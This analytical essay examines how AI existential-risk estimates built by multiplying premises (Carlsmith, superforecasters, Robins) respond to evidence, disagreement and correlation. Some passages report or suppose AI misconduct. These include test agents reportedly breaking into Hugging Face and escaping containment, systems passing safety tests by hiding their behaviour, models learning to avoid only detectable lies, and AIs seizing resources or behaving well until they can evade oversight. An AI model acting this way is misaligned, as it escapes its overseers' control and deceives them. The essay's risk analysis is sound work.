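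A fuller approach gives each premise a probability distribution, then repeatedly draws one value from each and multiplies them together. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* does this for Carlsmith's argument, with distributions fitted to the reviewers' spread. Half of the resulting risk estimates are below 1%, and a tenth are above 15%. When the essay starts from Carlsmith's own figures and gradually widens the distributions, the median estimate falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changes.

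Someone who needs a single probability of catastrophe for a decision should use the mean, as the essay argues, so the falling median is no reason to lower that probability. Suppose two premises are each equally likely to deserve a probability of 0.1 or 0.7, so that each averages 0.4. Their product is 0.01 in one case out of four, 0.07 in two and 0.49 in one. The median is 0.07, but the mean is 0.16, the same as 0.4 times 0.4.

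The essay treats the distributions as independent, though it concedes that they probably aren't. Judging by the reviewers' figures, this assumption matters a great deal. Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland are at or above Carlsmith on every premise, while Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner are at or below him on every one. Averaging the nine reviewers' figures for each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, but multiplying each reviewer's six figures and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. The second result is higher because people who give a high figure for one premise tend to give high figures for others. A tornado chart can't show this effect because it varies only one premise at a time.

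### Judging someone else's chart

- Recalculate one bar. Multiplying the baseline total by the premise's high value and dividing by its baseline value should give the right-hand end. If it doesn't, the author has changed something else too, or the model isn't a simple product.
- Find the range rule and check that the author applied it to every input. *Cost-effectiveness of biomarker-directed toripalimab plus chemotherapy for previously untreated extensive-stage small-cell lung-cancer* uses 95% confidence intervals where they exist and ±25% where they don't. With such a mixture, a long bar may reflect the fallback rule rather than real uncertainty.
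- Look for a reason behind the width. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of adebrelimab in combination with chemotherapy for first-line treatment* defends ±25% as a compromise, because ±10% might understate the uncertainty and ±50% might overstate it. Applied to Carlsmith's premises, ±25% would take incentives to exactly 1 and the last premise to an impossible 1.19. YHEC's *Univariate / one-way sensitivity analysis* (2016) prefers plausible extremes that rest on evidence or, failing that, on an expert's judgement.
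- See how far down each range goes. A chart that lowers a likely premise only from 0.8 to 0.7 can't show what refuting it would do.
- Compare the left arms with one another, then the right arms, before trusting the order of the bars.
- Check whether the axis is linear or logarithmic, and where the author cut off any bar that would reach zero.
- If the ranges come from a group of people, find out how many there were and whether one of them set several of the ends.
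- Ask for at least one calculation in which several premises move together. *Javelin Diagrams* proposes an extended tornado chart for such analyses, which also displays the probability that the decision would change.

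## What published revisions and disagreements show

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's argument, using nearly the same questionnaire as his earlier reviewers. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave final figures in May 2023. The table compares their median probability for each premise with Carlsmith's.

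| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Factor on the total | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 1.23 | +0.77 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | +0.81 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.45 | +0.73 |
| Damaging failures | 65% | 25% | 0.38 | −1.72 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.13 | −2.54 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.42 | −3.35 |

Their figures for all six premises give 0.21%, about a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's 5.14%. Their figures for the first three premises alone would double his total, but those for the other three divide it by 49. Someone who heard only their views on the first three would expect them to be more worried than Carlsmith.

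The superforecasters' higher probabilities for the first three premises did not offset their lower ones for the other three, partly because a probability cannot rise above 100%. Even if they had been certain of the first three, that would have multiplied Carlsmith's total by only 4.8, and their doubts about the rest would still have brought it down to 0.5%. They also disagreed with him more strongly where they were less confident than he was, by a total of 7.6 units of log-odds, compared with 2.3 where they were more confident.

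Headroom makes little difference when people disagree slightly, because most of a small upward change still fits under the ceiling, but it matters a great deal when they disagree strongly. If the downward differences had been only as large as the average upward one, 0.77, the total would have been 4.1%, not far below Carlsmith's. If the upward differences had instead been as large as the average downward one, 2.54, the total would have been 0.42%, less than a tenth of his.

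In log-odds, the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith on whether humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe, but their smaller difference on disempowerment lowered the total more. Carlsmith had put the catastrophe premise at 95%, so much of the difference lay at high probabilities, where a change in log-odds has less effect on the total. He had put disempowerment at 40%, and the superforecasters' lower estimate cut the total to an eighth.

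Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a matter of ethics and is less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. If he kept his own 95% for that premise and accepted their figures for the others, his overall estimate would be 0.5%.

### Why their direct estimate was 1%

The superforecasters also estimated the probability that all six premises are true. Their median estimate was 1%, almost five times the product of their medians for the individual premises.

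The median of several people's products can differ from the product of their medians, even if everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. Ann gives them 10% and 90%, Ben gives them 90% and 10%, and Carla gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so their median is 9%. Multiplying the medians gives the estimate of someone who holds the median view on every premise, and the group may contain few such people.

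Some of the superforecasters may also have judged the conclusion directly instead of multiplying. In its questionnaire, Good Judgment asked them whether the product of their premise probabilities differed from the estimate they would otherwise have given, since splitting an argument into many premises might push estimates down. The medians alone aren't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from this and how much from the way medians combine.

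The superforecasters' 1% estimate is the better figure for comparing overall worry, and it is a fifth of Carlsmith's. Their 0.2% figure is useful for seeing which premises they doubted.

The forecasters' answers to additional questions show how much the wording of a premise matters. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, but an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by then. The two terms are defined differently, so both answers can be right, but Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a gap. Using 40% instead of 80% would halve the product of the premises' probabilities.

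They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying that by their 40% gives 2.4%, more than twice their figure for the six-premise argument. This question allowed 130 more years and didn't require the catastrophe to happen the way Carlsmith describes.

### Why a disagreement isn't an update

The log-odds in the table measure how far apart two opinions are, not the strength of any evidence. Carlsmith and the superforecasters started from different views and weighed the same considerations differently, so their figures could differ without anything happening in the world. If Carlsmith copied their 5% for disempowerment, he would be treating their opinion as evidence against the premise with a Bayes factor of nearly 13.

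The superforecasters' opinion is still evidence of some strength. Estimating how strong requires comparing how likely they would be to give such low figures if the risk were high with how likely they would be to do so if it were low. Their record on short-range questions is a reason to listen to them, but it is weaker evidence of their accuracy about events several decades away.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The written arguments in the reviews hadn't moved him much, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he is. But he accepted that if higher figures from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried, by conservation of expected evidence. He hadn't written down a forecast of their answers, but he thinks he would have considered lower figures more likely, so the update could be small.

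For example, suppose his total was 10%, he thought there was a 75% chance that the superforecasters' figures would be lower, and he would have gone up to 13% if they weren't. Their lower figures should then bring him down to 9%, since three-quarters of 9 plus a quarter of 13 is 10. This is a much smaller change than adopting their 1%.

### Carlsmith's rise from 5% to above 10%

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10%. The notes he added to his report don't give new probabilities for the premises, so readers can only work out which changes could have caused the rise.

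Becoming certain of both feasibility and incentives would raise the total from 5.14% to 9.88%. A more plausible revision, to 80% for feasibility and 95% for incentives, would raise it to 7.5%. So even a long run of news about AI progress and commercial demand could not have doubled the total unless he also revised his estimates for alignment or the premises that follow it.

The old and new figures measure slightly different things. The 5% covers catastrophes in which all six premises are true. In a note, Carlsmith describes the new figure as his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which would include catastrophes in which a premise is false. He had estimated that those add perhaps one or two percentage points, so the comparable starting point is 6% or 7%.

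With the same allowance added, certainty about the first two premises would give a total between 10.9% and 11.9%, which is enough. But he would need to be completely or almost certain of both. At 80% and 95%, the total would be between 8.5% and 9.5%. He therefore probably also became more worried about a later premise or about the other routes.

Small changes to all six premises would explain the rise more easily. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 1.4 for each premise would bring the product to 10%. For example, feasibility would rise from 65% to 72%, incentives from 80% to 85%, and alignment difficulty from 40% to 48%.

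### A revision from 2.76% to 17.42%

Liam Robins has published his premises before and after a large revision of his estimate. In June 2025 he put the probability that AI would doom humanity by 2040 at 2.76%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he gives a figure more than six times as high.

Robins works from eleven claims that Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, calls the "Doom Train". Each claim is a reason to expect that AI won't destroy humanity, so a person who thinks doom is unlikely should accept at least one. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira warns that he didn't choose the claims carefully enough for anyone to treat them as independent and multiply probabilities across them. Robins multiplies anyway, though not in a single chain.

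His published totals match the following calculation. Let a be the probability that AGI arrives by 2040 and that AI can go far beyond human intelligence, which is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 in the 2026 version. Let u be the probability that, in addition, AI can be a physical threat, intelligence doesn't make it good, it tries to conquer the universe, and nobody manages to align it:

u = a × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.475.

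Humans then have a 30% chance of stopping it, and otherwise a 1% chance that it spares them. In the remaining futures with superintelligent AI, Robins leaves a 20% chance that things go badly regardless:

doom = u × 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.2 × (a − u) = 0.329 + 0.093 = 42.2%.

He calls this his inside view. In 2025 he multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed unworried. Together these reduced it to 9% of its original value. In 2026 he took a weighted average instead, giving 40% of the weight to his inside view and 60% to the superforecasters' estimate.

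The next table shows the effect of making his changes one at a time. The percentages in the left-hand column are his probabilities for the reassuring claims, so a decrease means doom is more likely.

| Change | Inside view | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First version, June 2025 | 30.6% | 2.76% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe: 50% to 25% | 37.5% | 3.38% |
| AGI isn't coming soon: 15% to 5% | 42.0% | 3.78% |
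| Intelligence yields moral goodness: 30% to 15% | 46.9% | 4.22% |
| Humans can stop a misaligned AGI: 20% to 30% | 42.2% | 3.80% |
| Drop the discounts for past predictions and for insiders | 42.2% | 8.44% |
| Cut the superforecasters' weight from 80% to 60% | 42.2% | 16.89% |
| Count their estimate as 0.88% instead of zero | 42.2% | 17.42% |

He left the other numbered claims alone. The eleventh claim, that worrying about doom is bad epistemology, never had a probability in the calculation.

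Robins raised his probability that AGI is coming soon from 85% to 95% after a year in which, by his account, AI agents improved enormously and AI produced breakthroughs in mathematics. Every route to doom in his model needs AGI, so the ratio rule applies exactly, and this change multiplied his inside-view estimate by 0.95/0.85, or 1.12. If he had kept the premise at 85% and made all his other changes, his estimate would have been 15.6% instead of 17.4%. Certainty that AGI is coming soon would now raise it only to 18.3%.

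Evidence of similar strength raises a risk estimate more when the premise starts further below 100%. Within days of his first post, Robins raised his probability that AI will try to conquer the universe from 50% to 75%, after reading a paper from the AI company Anthropic on misaligned behaviour in AI agents. That rise takes a Bayes factor of 3, slightly less than the 3.4 needed for the AGI premise. Yet it raised the inside view by a factor of 1.23, about twice the proportional increase from the AGI premise, even though futures that go badly without a conquest attempt diluted its effect.

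The changed method accounts for most of the total rise, as Robins acknowledges. Its share in percentage points depends on which change is made first. The method adds 13.6 of the 14.7 points if the premises change first, but 10.0 if the method does. On a logarithmic scale, its share is about 83% in either order, which is a good reason to use that scale to divide up revisions of this kind.

His old method also mistakenly multiplied the probability by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6, which he called Bayes factors. Bayes factors multiply the odds. Applying them that way would have given 3.8% for his first version and 5.1% for the corrected June version. With his 2026 premises, the old factors would give 6.2%, so some of the apparent rise comes from no longer making this mistake.

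Evidence and method are hard to separate completely in his case. He dropped the discount for insiders partly because he now thinks it was naive and partly because insiders have started to sound worried. He mentions a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to help pace AI development. He also trusts superforecasters less, partly because they gave only a 2.3% chance to an AI achievement at the International Mathematical Olympiad that then happened. Such evidence affects his overall estimate by changing his opinion of other people's judgement, so it can change the estimate much more than further proof that AGI is coming.

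His superforecaster figures also came from different sources. In 2025 he used the 0.12% from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which had recruited that group for its scepticism. The 0.88% in his new average comes from a broader survey and is the probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. His own estimate is the probability of "doom", which he notes some people use only for human extinction and others for anything that makes human life permanently much worse. Neither meaning matches the survey question, so the average combines two different events. He also says that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given 9.1%, and a weight of 40% would have given 25.7%.

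In a July 2025 conversation, Robins and Shapira argued for about ten minutes over whether intelligence yields moral goodness. Robins had put the probability at 30%, because there might be objective moral truths that a very intelligent being would discover. Shapira put it at 2%, replying that some psychopaths are highly intelligent and that human morality evolved because cooperation was beneficial. Robins conceded that someone might persuade him to lower his estimate to 15%, but he wanted to hear the other side first.

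Accepting 15% at that point would have raised his total only from 3.4% to 3.8%. They then spent half an hour on his three discounts, and his total ended at 8%, which required the discounts to become only about half as severe. His 2026 article starts its comparison from 3.38% and doesn't mention the 8%.

### Using forecasts from 2026 as premises

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more recent probability for a premise about advanced AI, that most of the institute's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a median of 80% when asked between 20 April and 11 May.

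The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that did this at ten times the cost wouldn't count, though it might well meet Carlsmith's description of an APS system.

If an argument for catastrophe by 2100 starts from this 80% probability of AGI, certainty about AGI can multiply its risk estimate by at most 1.25. According to Robins, the superforecasters' median probability that AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2.4% in the institute's next survey. If every such catastrophe requires AGI, certainty would raise 2.4% to 3.0%. If some can happen without AGI, the increase would be smaller. This calculation is rough because the two medians come from different surveys,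 but no plausible correction would make catastrophe certain once AGI arrived.

AGI is less likely to arrive by an earlier deadline, so confirming that it will can raise the risk estimate much more. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives the overall chance of AGI by that year. The right-hand column combines this chance with Carlsmith's other five figures, for illustration only, since he chose them for APS systems and the year 2070.

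| AGI by | Probability | Ceiling factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 5.00 | 1.6% |
| 2050 | 40% | 2.50 | 3.2% |
| 2065 | 60% | 1.67 | 4.7% |
| 2100 | 80% | 1.25 | 6.3% |

If AGI were certain to arrive by each deadline, all four totals would be 7.9%. The median expert already considers AGI likely by 2100, but unlikely by 2039. News that AGI will arrive decades sooner than expected could therefore make catastrophe by 2040 seem several times more likely, while hardly changing the estimate for the whole century.

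This also explains why people can react differently to the same event. Robins gives 95% to AGI by 2040, and the median expert's answers imply about 20% by 2039, though their definitions of AGI differ. If AGI arrived in 2035, the ratio rule would raise Robins's inside-view estimate by a factor of 1.05. An expert who started at 20% but agreed with all his other figures would go from 8.9% to 44.4%, a fivefold rise that would bring the two estimates level.

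The Forecasting Research Institute measured how its panel's opinions changed over nine months of AI progress. It asked panelists where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

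AI may be progressing faster than the panel expected. The panel also forecast the longest software tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. METR, which runs the benchmark, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Such a result could reasonably lead someone to expect AGI sooner, but it is much less directly relevant to whether humans would lose control of the system.

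### The agent incidents of summer 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 bear on control more directly. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robins notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted they can't prevent their models from breaking out of the isolated environments meant to contain them.

To measure how the incidents changed estimates of catastrophe, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* could serve as the earlier survey. It asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Robins dates the survey to May and June 2026, just before the incidents. Nobody appears to have published a repeat by early October.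 Robins says the superforecasters' estimates were already higher than in earlier surveys, so a further rise wouldn't necessarily be due to the incidents.

His own revision is a small substitute, and the incidents affected it in both directions. He took the agents' behaviour as weak evidence that intelligence doesn't make AI good, which was one reason he lowered that claim from 30% to 15%. But he also became more hopeful that humans could stop a misaligned AGI, because the incidents had revealed the danger without causing a catastrophe, and both companies and governments had responded. The two revisions almost cancel, taking the inside view from 42.0% up to 46.9% and back down to 42.2% (see the table of his changes).

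He had already considered 15% for the moral claim in 2025, and he says a general shift in his views on morality also contributed. If he would have made that change anyway, the incidents lowered his inside view on net.

Carlsmith's argument allows for the same two effects. He thinks "warning shots", such as attempts by early systems to deceive people or escape containment, would be important evidence that alignment is difficult. But he gave a 35% chance that damaging failures would not happen, partly because he expected warning shots to come first and people to respond.

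Suppose a reader thinks the incidents double the odds of the alignment premise (a Bayes factor of 2), and that the response to them halves the odds of the damaging-failures premise. The probability of alignment difficulty rises from 40% to 57%, the probability of damaging failures falls from 65% to 48%, and the total risk estimate rises from 5.1% to 5.4%. If the response also halves the odds of disempowerment, the total falls to 3.4%.

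Carlsmith gives several reasons not to rely on the response. Developers may correct the behaviour they observe without fixing the objective behind it. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems may also produce fewer warning shots because they are better at predicting what humans will notice, and people could mistake the absence of warning shots for success. Some organisations may also carry on despite knowing the danger, as countries have with climate change.

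A reader who finds these reasons convincing will raise the probability of the alignment premise in response to the incidents and leave the later premises unchanged, which brings the overall estimate to 7.3%. A follow-up survey that asked only for the probability of catastrophe could therefore show almost no change, even if most respondents had changed their minds about two or three premises. To detect those changes, it would have to ask about each premise separately.

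## When the simple arithmetic gives the wrong answer

The ratio rule assumes that evidence changes the probability of only one premise, and that the catastrophe can't happen if that premise is false. The agent incidents of summer 2026 don't fit the first assumption well, because they were evidence about both how hard alignment is and how people respond to failures.

### Evidence that bears on several premises

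If premises are correlated, proving one of them makes the others more likely too, so one might expect the total to rise by more than the ceiling factor. It doesn't. Let C be the conclusion and A a premise that C requires. C never happens without A, so "C and A" is the same event as C. By the definition of conditional probability:

P(C | A) = P(C and A) / P(A) = P(C) / P(A).

Learning only that A is true therefore multiplies the probability of C by exactly 1/P(A). This holds however strongly the other premises are correlated with A, because they don't appear in the derivation.

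The total already includes the correlation between the premises. Suppose premise A has a probability of 0.8, and premise B has a probability of 0.4 if A is true but only 0.1 if A is false. The probability that both are true is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Before anyone knows whether A is true, the probability of B is 0.34. Learning that A is true raises it to 0.4, but the product already used 0.4. The total therefore rises from 0.32 to 0.40, a factor of 1.25. Someone who also raised B above 0.4 because "A makes B more likely" would count the correlation twice.

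The opposite mistake is to multiply 0.8 by 0.34, which gives 0.27 instead of 0.32. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) points out that treating two claims as independent underestimates the probability that both are true when one makes the other more probable.

Most evidence falls short of proof. For any evidence E, the new total is

P(C | E) = P(A | E) × P(C | A and E).

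If E affects the probability of the conclusion only through A, the last factor stays at P(C | A). The total then follows the ratio rule and can't rise by more than a factor of 1/P(A). It can exceed that limit only if E would make the conclusion more likely even to someone who already knew A was true.

Suppose a trial finds that planning systems do much better than narrow tools, and also that several of the best ones passed their safety tests by hiding what they were doing. A reader raises the incentives premise from 0.8 to 0.95 and alignment difficulty, given strong incentives, from 0.4 to 0.5. Their product rises 48%, from 0.32 to 0.475, and Carlsmith's total rises from 5.14% to 7.63%. Certainty about the incentives premise would by itself have raised the total only to 6.42%. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the increase comes from the finding about hidden behaviour rather than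 from confirming that companies want such systems.

Shared evidence can also raise one premise and lower another, so that the effects cancel out. If the trial had found that the planning systems were profitable and fairly easy to control, a fall in the probability that alignment is difficult from 40% to just under 34% would have cancelled the gain from the incentives premise.

People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, have the same problem with "defeaters", the doubts that could undermine an argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives examples of how defeaters may depend on each other. One evaluation may provide evidence about two defeaters, one defeater may be more likely to hold if another does, and a system change that addresses one may make another irrelevant. The paper leaves a method for combining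 them to future work. For a short list of premises, the safest method is to estimate the probability of each one in order, given the new evidence and assuming all the premises above it are true, and then multiply the probabilities.

### Seeing a late event happen

Carlsmith's fourth premise is a conditional claim: if the first three premises are true, some deployed systems will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. If a study made a reader certain of this claim, the total would rise to 7.90%, but feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty would be as doubtful as before.

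If the damage actually occurred and the first three premises had also come true, only the last two would still be in doubt, and the overall probability would be 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%.

The total rises by a factor of 7.4 in this case, although the fourth premise has a ceiling factor of only 1.54. This is consistent with the derivation above because the reader has learned that all of the first four premises are true, which had a probability of 13.5%, and 1/0.135 is 7.4. The same reasoning works for weaker evidence. If a reader became 50% confident that the first four were all true, and learned nothing else, the total would be half of 38%, or 19%.

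In practice, a disaster might not settle whether all four premises were true. People could argue about whether the system had been seeking power, or whether its developers had skipped easy precautions. If the developers had skipped them, the alignment premise might still be false.

They would also learn how the disaster unfolded, which could matter as much as the fact that it happened. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure in increasingly serious incidents that humans still manage to contain. Such incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans, much as nuclear accidents helped to greatly reduce the use of nuclear power. But a deployed system with long-term goals might behave well until it had little to fear from being caught. His 40% for disempowerment has to cover all these cases. If people shut the systems down quickly, a reader might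 cut that 40% to 15%. The total would then be 14%, still almost three times what it was before the disaster.

Nate Soares doubts that the world would get such a warning. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argues that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He says Covid-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he bet that it wouldn't end gain-of-function research worldwide, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

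Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it would set off an extreme backlash. He was more sympathetic to the argument about capability. He said he had been thinking about revising his fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage and humanity losing power might be more closely correlated than his figures implied.

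Soares's rough figures for the six premises are 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. If the first four came true, his total would rise by a factor of only 1.4, to 95%, because he already expected them. The same disaster would change Carlsmith's estimate far more than Soares's.

Imagining a late event is also a good way to check a conditional probability. A reader who accepts 40% for disempowerment can imagine that the first three premises are confirmed and a trillion-dollar AI disaster has just happened, then ask whether a total of 38% still seems right. If 70% seems closer, the 40% figure for disempowerment is too low, and so is today's total.

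### Other routes to the catastrophe

If the premise is false, the simple product falls to zero, but someone worried about AI also cares about catastrophes that don't need all six premises. The formula behind Birnbaum importance allows for them. With R₁ for the total risk if the premise is true and R₀ for the total risk if it is false, it gives

total = p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₀.

If p changes to p′ while R₁ and R₀ stay the same, subtracting the old total from the new one gives

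change in total = (p′ − p) × (R₁ − R₀).

The simple product is the special case where R₀ is zero. For the incentives premise, R₁ is 6.4%. Suppose R₀ is 2%, perhaps because someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity.

| Probability of the incentives premise | Total with no other routes | Total if 2% remains when the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00% |
| 0.2 | 1.28% | 2.88% |
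| 0.8 | 5.14% | 5.54% |
| 0.95 | 6.10% | 6.20% |
| 1 | 6.42% | 6.42% |

Refuting the premise now leaves a risk of 2%, so the total falls by 64% rather than to zero. Proving the premise multiplies the total by 1.16 instead of 1.25, because some of the risk never depended on it. Refutation removes 3.54 percentage points and proof adds 0.88, both about 31% less than before, so the loss is still four times the gain. In general, the loss is p(R₁ − R₀) and the gain is (1 − p)(R₁ − R₀), so their ratio equals the premise's odds, whatever the risk from other routes.

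The size of R₀ varies from premise to premise. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that almost any story of this kind of catastrophe includes huge damage and a loss of human power. He can more easily imagine catastrophes in which one of two earlier premises fails, either because incentives are weak or because alignment is easy but people get it wrong anyway. He doesn't think such cases make up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. So refuting the disempowerment premise should bring that risk close to zero, while refuting the incentives premise should leave some of it.

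How much risk remains also depends on which outcomes the estimate covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential risk from AI into two terms. The first is the probability that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe and an existential outcome also occurs. The second is the probability of an existential outcome without such a catastrophe, for instance because people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. The paper states that the second term must not be left out unless it is explicitly assumed to be zero. It gives no number for either term, so it supports the structure of the calculation but not the 2% in the example.

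They also object to multiplying general factors such as capability, autonomy and access into a single risk score. A premise can be essential to one route to harm and irrelevant to another, but a zero for any factor would make the whole score zero. For example, a system with very little autonomy could still help a person who wanted to do harm.

Bentham's Bulldog uses five premises to estimate a 2.6% risk from misaligned AI. According to Max Harms, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher who replied to his review, he also puts the risk of catastrophe through misuse at 8%. If the two don't overlap, his total is 10.6%. Proof that today's training methods will align AI systems would refute the misalignment argument but remove only about a quarter of the total risk, because the 8% from misuse would remain.

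It might even remove less, since more futures would contain powerful systems that faithfully serve whoever controls them. If R₀ is higher than R₁, the formula gives a negative result for confirming the premise, and evidence for it lowers the total. By contrast, proof that nobody will ever build superintelligent agents should reduce both figures, at least as far as the misuse would have needed such agents.

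Harms adds several routes, including a single rogue system in a world of mostly well-behaved ones, and competition that gradually pushes people aside. He also thinks there must be routes nobody has thought of. That is a good reason to keep R₀ above zero, but it doesn't determine how far above. An author who wants to include unknown routes should give a separate figure for them, so readers can see how much of the total doesn't depend on any listed premise.

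### Small gains on many premises

Raising one premise's probability from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the overall estimate by 19% in relative terms. If all six premises of an argument rise from 0.8 to 0.95, the estimate goes from 26% to 74%.

| Premises raised from 0.8 to 0.95 | Total | Rise from the latest one, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.2% | |
| 1 | 31.1% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 37.0% | 5.8 |
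| 3 | 43.9% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 52.1% | 8.2 |
| 5 | 61.9% | 9.8 |
| 6 | 73.5% | 11.6 |

Each step multiplies the total by 1.1875, but the total is larger each time, so the last premise adds more than twice as many percentage points as the first, although the evidence is no stronger. A reader who dismissed each finding because it made little difference would badly underestimate the total.

Carlsmith's own argument starts lower, but the gains can compound in the same way. If evidence with a Bayes factor of 4.75 supported each of his six premises, the combined probability would rise from 5.14% to 44%. Most of the increase would come from the two 40% premises, which would each rise to 76%.

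The percentage rise in the total can also hide a large change when the total is already high. Suppose five premises are certain and only the sixth is in doubt. Raising its probability from 0.8 to 0.95 still increases the total by 19%, but it cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 20% to 5%. In Carlsmith's argument, the same increase cuts that chance only from 94.9% to 93.9%.

The same low ceiling factor can cut a pessimist's estimated chance of safety by a larger proportion than an optimist's. Soares already gives feasibility 85%, so its ceiling factor is only 1.18. If he became certain of it, his estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 69% to 81%, and his estimated chance of avoiding it would fall from 31% to 19%, a drop of about two-fifths. Anyone who reports how much a finding changes the total risk should also report the change in the chance of safety, at least when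 the total is above about one half.

### Whether the stated headroom is real

All these calculations take an author's probabilities as given. Critics of the method say that authors who multiply many premises tend to set those probabilities too low. If so, confirming a premise should raise their risk estimates by less than the calculations suggest.

The best-known example is Nate Silver's estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) recounts, Silver reached this figure by giving Trump a 50% chance of passing each of six stages. Yudkowsky objected that a candidate who had already passed five stages would probably have a much better than even chance of passing the sixth, and he called the mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". In Harms's summary, people who make this mistake don't update far enough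 on the earlier stages, forget that there may be other ways to reach the conclusion, and prefer middling probabilities.

A small model shows how the first of these affects headroom. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that the world is "fragile". Each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true in a fragile world and a 30% chance in a robust one, and nothing else connects them. Each premise taken alone then has a probability of 60%, and multiplying 60% six times gives 4.7%. But each premise that comes true makes it more likely that the world is fragile, so the probability of each later premise, given the earlier ones, rises.

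| Premise | Correct probability, given the ones before it | Headroom | Ceiling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% | 1.67 |
| Second | 75% | 25% | 1.33 |
| Third | 84% | 16% | 1.19 |
| Fourth | 88% | 12% | 1.14 |
| Fifth | 89% | 11% | 1.12 |
| Sixth | 90% | 10% | 1.11 |

The correct total is 26.6%, more than five times the forecaster's 4.7%. The forecaster, who gave the sixth premise 60%, would think that confirming it could multiply the total by 1.67, but the correct figure is 1.11. Three-quarters of the gap between 60% and 100% comes from the forecaster's failure to assume that the first five premises are true when estimating the sixth.

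This concerns confirming the conditional claim. If the forecaster learned only that the sixth premise was true, and nothing about the others, the total would rise by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to 44%. Learning this would also be evidence that the world is fragile.

When premises are true or false together, all but one of them should be set to 100%, which leaves them no headroom. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of a series of events and gets 0.4%. It tells readers who think some of the events are almost inseparable to keep the probability of the least likely one and set the rest to 100%. Its example is that progress in robot bodies and computer chips might be so closely linked that one wouldn't happen without the other.

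*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together about once in ten million cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 20% of the time, and using ten gives no more protection than using one.

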